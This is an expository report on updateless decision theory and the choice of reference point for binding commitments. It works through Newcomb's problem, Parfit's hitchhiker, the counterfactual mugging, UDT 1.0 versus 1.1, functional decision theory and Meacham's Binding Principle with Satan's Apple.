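# Updateless decision theory and the choice of reference point for self-binding commitments

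## Predictors, priors and binding: the background

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under most such theories, an agent updates its beliefs on everything it has observed and then picks the best action. An agent that follows UDT instead picks the best policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make. It judges policies by the beliefs it had, or would have had, before it observed anything, and then takes the action that the best policy assigns to its actual observation. The two methods usually agree, but they can differ when someone predicts the agent's behaviour and acts on the prediction, because the prediction may depend on how the agent would respond to observations it never makes.

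UDT is one of several proposals on which agents should act as they would have bound themselves to act. Each proposal needs a set of beliefs and values by which to judge the binding. In this report, that set is called the reference point. The term is unrelated to the "reference point" in prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice under risk.

### Credences, utilities and updating

A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and a utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes it this way:

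EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w)

The sum runs over every way w the world might be, and u(w) is the utility of the world being that way. Meacham leaves cr(w : a), the credence in w given the act a, as a placeholder because rival decision theories define it differently.

An agent's prior is the credences it holds before seeing a given body of evidence. Updating replaces these credences with the prior's probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe updating as starting with a large collection of possible environments and ruling out those that conflict with the observed facts.

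Suppose a bag holds two balls. The agent gives credence 1/2 to both being red and 1/2 to one being red and the other white. Someone offers a bet that pays $4 if both are red and costs $5 otherwise. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, the bet's expected utility is 1/2 × 4 − 1/2 × 5 = −0.5, so the agent declines. The agent then draws a ball at random, and it is red. The probability of drawing a red ball is 1 from the all-red bag and 1/2 from the mixed bag, so the agent's credence in the all-red bag rises to (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3. The same bet now has an expected utility of 2/3 × 4 − 1/3 × 5 = 1, and the agent accepts.

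Planning ahead would have produced the same choices. Under the prior, the chance of a red draw is 3/4, so the policy "bet after red, decline after white" is worth 3/4 × 1 = 0.75. Always betting is worth −0.5 and never betting is worth 0. When a predictor is involved, the best plan can differ from what the agent would choose after updating.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case with a predictor, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor, who has since gone away, has already forecast the choice. If she forecast that the agent would take only the opaque box, she put $1,000,000 in it; otherwise she left it empty. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which she has been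 right 99% of the time.

| | She forecast one box | She forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, however likely the agent thinks it is that the million is there. A CDT agent therefore takes both.

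Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, conditional on performing it. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this as asking which act would be the best news to hear one had performed. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the calculation for an agent who is 95% confident that the predictor is right. Taking one box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and taking both is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so an EDT agent takes one box.

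The theories can disagree even when the predictor is barely better than chance, since with these prizes EDT favours one box as soon as her accuracy passes 50.05%. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses this to describe Newcomb scenarios that could actually take place, in which the predictor only exploits statistical patterns among the participants. He thinks it is rational to take both boxes in these scenarios. He also observes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus.

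One-boxers point out that they mostly leave rich and two-boxers mostly do not. The textbook counters with an argument about a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would pay more. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent knows her advice before she gives it and can follow it even if she does not exist. Defenders of two-boxing reply that one-boxers end up richer because the predictor gave them better options. Someone who leaves with $1,000,000 had a choice between that and $1,001,000.

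The dispute is not limited to Newcomb's original problem about boxes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) defines a *Newcomblike* problem as any problem in which an action provides evidence about the world beyond its causal effect.

### The transparent version

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see what is in both boxes before choosing. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she forecasts that the agent will take that box alone *on seeing it full*. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* explains that the last condition is needed because an agent might take both boxes when the second is full and only the second when it is empty. No predictor could follow the simpler rule "fill the box if and only if the agent will take one" with such an agent, since the forecast would be wrong whether she filled the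 box or left it empty. The predictor must also be fallible, or else an agent who sees a full box and considers taking both would be considering something impossible.

Here CDT and EDT agree on taking both boxes. The CDT agent reasons as before. The EDT agent has updated on seeing the million, so leaving the $1,000 behind would no longer be good news about the second box and would only lose $1,000. The predictor foresees this, so both agents nearly always find the second box empty. Anyone who takes the argument from wealth seriously must therefore count it against EDT as well, though it seemed at first to favour EDT.

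EDT agents can foresee this problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that such an agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid learning whether the box is full. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a similar exercise, in which the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays 100,000. If the agent pays, it will take one box and can expect 850,000 after the fee. If it refuses, it will see the contents, take both boxes whatever it sees, and can expect only 51,000. It is odd for a rational agent to pay to avoid perfectly accurate information.

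### Parfit's hitchhiker

A case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure with higher stakes. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 there and pay her. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

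Neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent would pay once it reached the city. The CDT agent would see that paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. The EDT agent would already know that it was safe, so paying would be evidence only of a $1,000 loss. Each can work this out in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them both behind.

Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. In the desert the agent ranks "ride and pay" far above "stay and die", but once in the city it refuses to pay, even though nothing unexpected has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes more familiar failures of planning, such as the person who always intends to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence whenever the moment comes. Her preferences reverse as the indulgence draws near, whereas the hitchhiker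 cares about its life and its $1,000 to the same degree throughout. Only its position changes. In the city it cannot causally influence the driver's decision, which matters to CDT, and it is no longer uncertain about that decision, which matters to EDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker as precisely equivalent to leaving the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem. Yet many people want to pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing causes this difference, and suggest that refusing to pay looks like betraying someone who saved the hitchhiker's life. If they are right, the common intuition in favour of paying is weaker evidence about rational choice than it seems, because it may partly be a moral intuition about promises.

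### Binding

Binding means making a later action irrevocable now. Meacham, discussing 2004 work by the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, distinguishes two ways to understand this ability. It could be an extra option, which lets the agent pick a whole course of action and go straight to the outcome that course would have produced. Or it could be extra willpower, which ensures that the agent always carries out its plans. Only the extra option changes the result here, because an agent that faithfully follows CDT cannot carry out a plan to act against it, however strong its will. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz says that an agent with this option turns its future self into an automaton, which executes the plan without deciding anything.

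Suppose the driver errs one time in a hundred in either direction. A hitchhiker who is bound to pay expects to lose 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. One who promises to pay but will refuse expects to lose 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. The hitchhiker should therefore be willing to pay any price below $979,010 to bind herself to paying the driver $1,000 later.

Binding can benefit an agent even when nobody predicts her choices. In a case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, the first worth 1/2 a unit of utility, the next 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, she loses 10 units. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused every one. If she could have bound herself to stop after the first hundred, she would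 have kept nearly the whole apple and avoided the loss.

Whether an agent can gain from binding itself also depends on timing. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that an agent who knows about Newcomb's problem before the prediction should commit to taking one box if it can. A CDT agent has reason to do so only before the predictor makes her forecast, because a later commitment could not influence it. An EDT agent facing transparent boxes can still gain from binding itself after the forecast, as long as it has not yet looked. Meacham describes a predictor who makes her forecast before the agent is born, so a CDT agent could never bind itself in time.

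Most agents cannot bind themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this need not matter, because if it is rational to commit in advance, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Defenders of CDT can accept the premise and deny the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains their view that cultivating a disposition to take one box may be rational even though taking one box is not. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne similarly blame the bad results on the inability to bind oneself rather than on standard decision theory. Meacham disagrees, arguing that a choice with binding options is a different choice, and that doing well in it does not excuse a theory that leads an agent to disaster when it cannot bind itself.

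Even if Meacham is right about this, it is hard to say what one would have bound oneself to do. In a case Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a second predictor puts the million in the opaque box only for agents she expects to take *two* boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge case, but committed one-boxers find $1,000 there and committed two-boxers find $1,001,000. Whether to become a committed one-boxer depends on which predictor one is more likely to meet, and Schwarz sees no way to tell without more information about the world. A reader of his post replied that people reward trustworthiness all the time and that vengeful predictors are rare. That may well be so, but one learns this from experience, and an agent that had set its experience aside could not appeal to it.

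So if one should act as one would have bound oneself to act, from which perspective is that binding to be judged? The answer can decide what an agent does, as in the counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for money after a coin toss that the agent has already lost. Meacham, whose own rule relies on the agent's "initial" credences, admits that the word is open to several readings. There are four main candidates:

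- The agent's present self judges the binding by the credences and values it has now, with everything it has learned so far included.
- An actual past self judges it by the credences that the agent really held at some earlier time, perhaps the first it ever had.
- A self without evidence judges it by an ur-prior, the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence at all.
- An idealised adviser, either an imagined improved version of the agent or an ideal subject in its place, judges the binding and recommends what to do.

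## How updateless decision theory chooses a policy

### Counterfactual mugging

In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov posted a problem called *Counterfactual Mugging* on LessWrong, the web forum where UDT took shape. A predictor with a reputation for perfect honesty tosses a fair coin, which lands tails. She asks the agent for $100 and explains that on heads she would have given the agent $10,000, but only if she had predicted that it would pay on tails. The agent first heard about the game after the toss, so it had no chance to bind itself, and it will never meet her again.

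Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying simply loses $100. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying on tails had an expected value of

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. CDT and EDT agents both refuse. As with the transparent boxes, the entry on UDT at LessWrong notes, an EDT agent would have bound itself to paying at any time before it learned the result, and a CDT agent only before the predictor modelled it.

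One of Nesov's readers argued that an agent that does not yet know how the coin landed should want to be the kind of agent that pays, because that gives it a 50% chance of $10,000. If it wants to be that kind of agent, the reader said, it should pay when tails comes up. Another reader answered that heads and tails are no longer equally likely, since the predictor has already tossed the coin. The two readers agree on the facts but disagree about whether the agent should choose by its credences from before the toss or by those it has now.

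LessWrong's reference entry *Counterfactual Mugging* contrasts the case with Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker. In those cases, the agent that sticks to the better policy usually benefits itself, by leaving with the million or getting out of the desert. In the mugging, the agent that pays gets nothing, and the whole benefit goes to a possible self who saw heads. This weakens the argument from wealth. Among agents who saw tails, those who refused are $100 richer than those who paid, and the payers do better only if one also counts the agents who saw heads.

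Nesov made the case harder by stipulating that the coin is deterministic. Even if quantum mechanics implies that there are many parallel worlds, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them, so the agent cannot justify paying by assuming that a real counterpart elsewhere receives the $10,000. It could instead justify paying by supposing that it might be the predictor's simulation. LessWrong's entry on UDT notes that CDT and EDT agents who take this possibility seriously can also pay. A UDT agent pays even if it is certain that it is not a simulation.

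Some people find it easier to accept paying in more familiar settings. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a friend, Bob, who buys a $100 lottery ticket on your behalf while you are out. Only two tickets remain and one wins $10,000, so the ticket is worth $5,000 when he buys it. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Several readers thought that you owe it to him. Others replied that you have a long friendship with Bob and want him to do such favours again, and neither is true of the predictor. The comparison therefore supports UDT less than it seems to.

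### How the verdict depends on the prior

Nesov's sum uses a credence of 1/2 in heads. Let p stand for whatever credence in heads the agent uses to judge its policies. Paying on tails is then worth

10,000p − 100(1 − p) = 10,100p − 100

which is positive when p is greater than 1/101, or just under 1%. At p = 1/50 the policy is worth $102. At p = 1/200 it loses $49.50, and at p = 0, the credence of an agent that has seen tails and updated, it loses the full $100.

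The predictor does not have to be perfect either. If she is equally likely to misjudge payers and refusers, the agent should pay at even odds as long as her accuracy is above 50.5%.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from later in 2009, raised the question of where the 0.5 comes from. Because Nesov's coin is deterministic, an earlier self that knew enough physics to foresee tails would have had a p near 0 and would have advised refusing. Only a self ignorant of the mechanism would have had a p of 0.5. The choice of prior is harder still if the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, since calculation alone could settle the result.

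The prior must also cover the other games the agent might have met. Another reader proposed a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay in Nesov's game. Suppose the agent is about to meet No-mega with probability q and Nesov's predictor with probability 1 − q. Paying is worth 4,950(1 − q) and refusing is worth 10,000q, so the agent should adopt the paying policy only if q is below 99/299, about 33%. A critic in the same thread asked why an agent that has since met Nesov's predictor, and knows that No-mega is not around, should keep using the old value of q. Defenders answered that No-mega is far less probable than the game the agent faces. This helps only if the prior also assigns No-mega a much lower probability, and an agent that had never heard of either predictor might have had no reason to think one more likely than the other.

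### Dai's proposal

Wei Dai published UDT in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He imagined the agent as a computer program with source code S. It receives an input X, a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y, which is its decision. Dai treated the world as a program too, with S running somewhere inside it. The agent may not know which program the world is, so it has a list of candidates, and it has a utility function U over their execution histories E₁, E₂ and so on, which are complete records of how each candidate runs. For each possible output Y, it forms a probability distribution Pr_Y over combinations of these histories. It then returns the output with the highest value of

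Σ Pr_Y(E₁, E₂, …) · U(E₁, E₂, …)

The distribution changes with Y because S may run in more than one place. If S returns Y on input X, then every other run of S on X also returns Y, as does any program that is logically equivalent to S. A predictor's accurate model of the agent works in much the same way. Dai assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplied the probabilities. He did not explain how an agent could trace all the consequences of returning Y, and he described how to handle mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

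Dai wrote the counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. (His version swaps heads and tails; the figures here follow Nesov's.) An agent that pays on tails finishes with nothing after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses finishes with $100 either way, so paying is $4,950 better on average, as before. On receiving the input "tails", the agent still counts the run in which the coin lands heads, because its output on "tails" affects what the predictor does in that run.

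Most observations are not like this. Dai pointed out that the agent can ignore any candidate world that never gives S the input X and does not depend logically on S's output. Ignoring such worlds has the same effect as updating, though the agent never sets their probabilities to zero or rescales the rest.

He illustrated this with an urn containing five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one by one, and before each draw the agent must state a probability that the ball will be red. The agent's score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The policy with the best average score is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red: 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, 3/8 after two. An updating agent would give the same numbers, but the UDT agent arrives at them by finding the rule for responding to draws that scores best on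 average across all the orders in which the balls might come out.

### From UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1

Dai's original proposal now goes by the name UDT 1.0, and a revised version is called UDT 1.1. The difference between them is easiest to see beside an ordinary updateful choice:

Updateful choice: argmaxₐ E(U | S(o) = a, O = o)

UDT 1.0: argmaxₐ E(U | S(o) = a)

UDT 1.1: π* = argmax_π E(U | S = π), then do π*(o)

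Here o is the observation the agent has received, and a is an action it could take. S(o) = a means that the agent's decision procedure returns a when given o, and O = o means that the agent actually observes o. E is an expected value calculated from the prior, the vertical bar means "given that", and argmax picks the option with the highest value. In the last formula, π is a policy, and S = π means that the procedure responds to every observation as π prescribes. The best policy is π*, and π*(o) is the action it assigns to o.

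The formulas condition on the choice, as EDT does. In the counterfactual mugging, the observation o is "tails". The updateful formula also conditions on O = tails, which rules out the $10,000, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. UDT 1.0 omits this condition, so paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is still worth $0. UDT 1.1 gives the same answer because the agent has a decision to make only on tails, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing what to do on tails.

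UDT 1.0 can go wrong when the agent could face a decision under more than one observation. LessWrong's entry on UDT credits Dai himself with discovering this, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*, and gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice between $10 and $20. She also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ.

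| Choice on heads | Choice on tails | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $20 | $10 | $0 |
| $10 | $20 | $0 |

A UDT 1.0 agent that sees heads chooses only its output on heads, so it has to estimate what it would have done on tails. Suppose it treats the two outputs as independent and assigns credence c to the claim that it would take $10 on tails. Then taking $10 on heads is worth 10c and taking $20 is worth 20(1 − c), so it takes $10 if c is above 2/3. If it had similar expectations on seeing tails, it would take $10 there too, and its low expectation of itself would be correct. A UDT 1.1 agent compares all four rows of the table and always takes $20.

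The agent in this example could also have avoided the problem by assuming that its two outputs must match, but that assumption doesn't help in Dai's own example. A predictor copies an agent, labels the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they make the same choice. What should copy 1 assume about copy 2?

- If it assumes that copy 2 will choose the same as it does, both options are worth nothing.
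- If it assumes that copy 2 will choose the opposite, both options are worth $10, so it might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, and both get nothing.

A UDT 1.1 agent lists four policies and finds two good ones: "A if 1, B if 2" and "B if 1, A if 2". They are equally good, but the copies run the same procedure, so they break the tie the same way. Each copy then looks up its own number and does what the chosen policy assigns to that number.

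A UDT 1.0 agent can succeed at this. If it expected copy 1 to choose A and copy 2 to choose B, whatever it did itself, it would choose correctly in either role. But its designer would have to build the answer into its expectations for every problem of this kind, which UDT 1.1 makes unnecessary.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, set out the revised procedure formally. The agent calculates, for every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs,

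EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where E ranges over execution histories and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. It finds the best mapping, f*, and on receiving input X it returns f*(X). Nothing in the calculation depends on X. The agent could do it once, before it had observed anything, and from then on it would only need to remember f*.

### Why the agent must make two changes

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* argues that, to be updateless, an agent must stop conditioning on what it has observed as well as choose among policies. A mechanised causal graph is a diagram of causes and effects with separate nodes for the agent's decision and the decision rule behind it. In Newcomblike problems, the predictor's forecast depends on the decision rule.

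An agent pays in the counterfactual mugging only if it makes both of these changes, evaluating a whole policy and leaving out the observation. If it chooses a policy but still takes into account that the coin landed tails, "pay on tails" costs $100 for certain and "refuse on tails" costs nothing, so it refuses, just as it would if it were choosing an act. A CDT agent that ignores the result of the toss but still chooses an act also refuses. In the graph, intervening on the decision cuts it off from the policy, so the forecast doesn't change. The agent therefore expects paying to cost it $50 on average, half of $100, and to bring in nothing.

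UDT 1.0 is only an apparent counterexample. A UDT 1.0 agent chooses an action and still pays, but it is choosing its procedure's output on a particular input, which amounts to a single line of a policy. The agent has trouble with the $10 and $20 because it settles the lines one at a time.

The word "updateless" can suggest an agent that pays no attention to what it sees. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem shows why this is a misunderstanding. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time about what the agent would do on seeing a full box, the four possible policies have these values:

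| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take it alone | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take it alone | Take it alone | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take it alone | $10,010 |

The best policy prescribes different actions for the two observations. A UDT agent that finds the second box empty takes the $1,000, because leaving it would gain nothing under any forecast. The agent uses what it sees to determine which part of its policy applies, not to decide which policy is best.

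Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give a general argument for choosing this way in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An agent that chooses policies can always pick the one that matches what an updating agent would do, but an updating agent cannot always act as the best policy prescribes. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent that chooses policies does better whenever the two methods disagree. This is correct if "better" means higher expected utility under the prior the agent used to compare policies. But the agent that refused to pay did better by the credences of someone who has seen tails. The argument therefore supports UDT only for those who already accept that the prior is the right standard.

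### What a choice influences

To calculate a policy's value, an agent also needs a view about what would be different if it followed that policy. Soares and Fallenstein treat this as a separate question. They describe UDT as combining two ideas, which are to choose policies and to imagine the agent's *algorithm* returning a different output, so that everything running the same algorithm changes too. They credit David Gauthier with arguing in 1994 for choosing policies, and mention Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's work on binding and Meacham's similar rule.

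The twin prisoner's dilemma isolates the second idea. An agent plays against an exact copy of itself, and each must cooperate or defect without knowing what the other does. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Neither player observes anything before choosing, so whether they are updateless makes no difference. A CDT agent takes its copy's choice as given. If p is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent defects, and so does its copy. An agent that regards both moves as outputs of one algorithm sees that it can get only 2 or 1, so it cooperates.

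*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* classifies theories along both dimensions. In an evidential theory, the agent conditions on its choice. In a causal theory, it intervenes in a model of physical causes. In a functional theory, it intervenes in a model that also includes logical connections, such as the one between two runs of the same algorithm. Any of these can be updateful or updateless, which gives six theories:

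| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a theory's recommendation depends only on whether it is updateless. The three updateless theories recommend taking one box, and the other three recommend taking both. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, updatelessness doesn't change the recommendation. Updateless CDT, for example, recommends one box in Newcomb's problem because the graph treats the agent's decision rule as a physical cause of the forecast, but it still recommends defecting against a copy of the agent.

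Soares and Fallenstein find a similar weakness in updateless CDT in a blackmail case. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost her and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million. She wants to avoid the damage, so she releases the virus only if she is confident that the agent will pay. An updateless CDT agent refuses to pay as long as its choice of policy causally influences her prediction. But suppose she bases the prediction on a copy of the agent's original source code, which she stole before the agent considered the matter. The agent's choice cannot causally influence what that copy does, and Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an updateless CDT agent would pay. An agent that takes logical connections into account reasons that the copy will reach the same conclusion it does, so it refuses and never receives the threat.

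Before Dai devised UDT, Eliezer Yudkowsky had been working on a "timeless decision theory", which uses logical connections but is not updateless. He summarised it in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). A timeless agent chooses as though it controlled the output of an abstract computation. Dai devised UDT partly because Yudkowsky had not yet published the details of his theory. An older LessWrong entry on UDT explains that a timeless agent does what it would have committed to given everything it has observed so far. It therefore refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging, even though it recognises that the predictor's model and its own reasoning are logically connected.

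### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017, is the best-known successor to these ideas. Their formula is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of causal and logical dependencies, x is what the agent has observed, and V is the value of the outcome. The operator "do" means that the agent sets a variable by intervention and the change spreads only to whatever depends on that variable in G. Here the variable is the output of the agent's own decision procedure on inputs P, G and x. A CDT agent conditions on a new observation, whereas an FDT agent changes which output it imagines setting. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the FDT agent considers what would follow if its procedure returned "one box" on seeing a full box, and finds that the box would then probably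 be full.

In this form FDT resembles UDT 1.0, because the agent picks one output for one input. LessWrong's older entry therefore lists FDT's lack of the UDT 1.1 fix as a difference between the theories. But Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent compares whole policies, and that the simpler formula gives the same results in all the cases they discuss.

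A more lasting difference is in how the agent works out the consequences of its choice. FDT agents intervene on a graph, whereas Dai hoped that an agent could simply condition on its choice, as an EDT agent does, if it could be uncertain about logical facts. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* suggests that this difference may matter little in practice. Updateless EDT and FDT seem to disagree only about cases that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion, in which a hidden condition causes both a love of smoking and cancer.

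Neither approach is complete. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows how an agent could learn the logical part of its graph from observation. Soares and Fallenstein describe an alternative that needs no graph. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each one searches for a proof that some policy of its algorithm would lead to that outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof.

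The search can go wrong because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose an algorithm always returns "Low", when "High", "Medium" and "Low" would yield 3, 2 and 1. One can prove that it does not return "Medium", and therefore also that *if* it returned "Medium" the outcome would be 3, so the search may identify "Medium" as the best policy. An agent that applies the search to its own algorithm avoids this error, because it would adopt any policy it had proved it would not adopt, which would make the proof false. But the method still requires certainty about outcomes, so it does not extend easily to problems that involve chance.

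Whether an agent hands over the $100 depends on its prior, so even a complete theory of logical consequences would not settle the question. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula starts with a distribution P, and they allow the agent's model of the world to be already updated on its observations. An FDT agent pays if P gives heads a credence of 1/2. It refuses if it had already learned that the coin landed tails when it formed P, because its policy can then no longer affect what happens if the coin lands heads. UDT 1.1 leaves the same choice of prior open.

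## Committing from the present moment onwards

The most modest prior an agent could use is the credences it has now. At time t, an agent has credences crₜ, which take in everything it has learned so far, and utilities uₜ. If it can bind itself, it picks the policy π with the highest value of

Σ crₜ(w : π) · uₜ(w)

This is Meacham's formula for expected utility, with a policy in place of an act. As before, CDT and EDT agents calculate crₜ(w : π) differently. The sum does not depend on what an earlier self believed or wanted. An agent that has already heard "tails" in the counterfactual mugging gives heads a credence of 0, so it has no reason to commit to paying. It does have reason to commit to paying the next such predictor if she has not yet made her prediction or tossed her coin.

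This reference point requires no new theory of rational choice, because the agent can use CDT or EDT to evaluate binding itself as it would any other act. The agent also never chooses something that looks worse to it at the moment of choice, because once it has bound itself it has nothing left to choose.

### Extra options and extra resolve

That last claim holds only if binding means having an extra option, the first of the two senses that Meacham distinguishes. He defines it with a decision tree, a diagram in which each choice leads to the later choices it makes possible. A "comprehensive strategy" assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. An agent that can bind itself has, at each point in the tree, an extra act for every such strategy, and each extra act leads straight to the outcome that following the strategy would have produced. An agent can also bind itself in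 part, by fixing what it will do in a certain situation and leaving the rest open.

In the second sense, extra resolve, the agent still faces each later choice, so CDT or EDT may recommend abandoning its plan. Meacham notes that one could instead describe a person with an iron will as picking the final outcome at the start, which would turn resolve into an option.

### Satan's Apple

The case of Eve and the apple shows how much the extra option can be worth. With Meacham's numbers, the first n pieces give her 1 − 1/2ⁿ units of utility, so she risks a loss of 10 for a gain that never exceeds 1. The case comes from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003), a draft of the 2004 paper he discusses, which treats two versions of it.

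In one version, Eve decides all at once which pieces to take. Satan argues that she must include piece 1, since she does better with it whatever else she takes, and that the same goes for every other piece. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that this reasoning is sound only when there are finitely many options. If you are choosing among finitely many outfits and your green trousers improve every one, the best outfit includes them. But Eve has no best set of pieces, because she could always add one more to any finite set. She should take some large finite number of pieces, though no particular number is the right one.

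In the other version, Satan offers the pieces one at a time, and the answer depends on how Eve's current choice affects her later ones. If she can bind herself, her problem is the same as in the first version. If she cannot, and is sure that taking this piece will not affect whether she takes the others, Arntzenius and colleagues hold that she is rationally required to take every piece. Planning to stop after a million does not help her, because when Satan offers the next piece, she will still do better by taking it.

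Arntzenius and colleagues try to make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 wants only what is best for Eve. He cannot influence the others, so he recommends taking piece 37. An adviser who followed EDT and thought the others were like him might refuse, since his refusal would be evidence that they would refuse too, but Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists and reject that reasoning. They conclude that Eve can make no mistake and still be ruined, because she cannot bind herself.

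The advisers make Eve's ruin look less like a failure of reason, but they do so by dividing her into many people, and whether one person over time should count as many is part of the dispute. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) point out in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* that Eve's reasoning puts her in much the same position as someone with circular preferences, which philosophers usually regard as plainly irrational. Someone could exploit her for money in the same way, although none of her preferences is obviously defective.

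### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalises the defence of Eve into the Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed to him that this was their view.

The principle would excuse much besides Satan's Apple. In Death in Damascus, a case from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man can go to Damascus or Aleppo. Death has already written down the city where she will look for him, based on a very reliable prediction. If he expects to go to Aleppo, he should think that Death is there, so CDT favours Damascus, and vice versa. In Reed Richter's version, he starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals eat anyone still on the road. A few steps towards Aleppo make him more confident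 that Death is waiting there, so he turns round, and soon he turns round again. He wanders unhappily for four hours, though he could have foreseen this. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk straight to it. Unlike Eve's case, this one does not depend on infinitely many choices.

Meacham rejects the principle by comparing it with another defence of CDT. Some philosophers reply to Death in Damascus that the man's difficulty tends to disappear if he can perform a "mixed act", letting a chance device decide where he goes. But if Death cannot predict the device, the man has a 50% chance of survival, where before he had almost none. This is a different and much better situation, and CDT's good advice there does not excuse its bad advice in the original one. Meacham thinks the same is true of binding. Omniscience would also be useful, but a theory's bad results for agents who lack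 it still count against the theory.

He accepts the weaker principle that a result does not count against any particular decision rule if *no* rule could avoid it without binding. This does not help CDT, because some rules would keep Eve in the garden without binding. His own cohesive decision theory, covered in the next section, permits her to stop.

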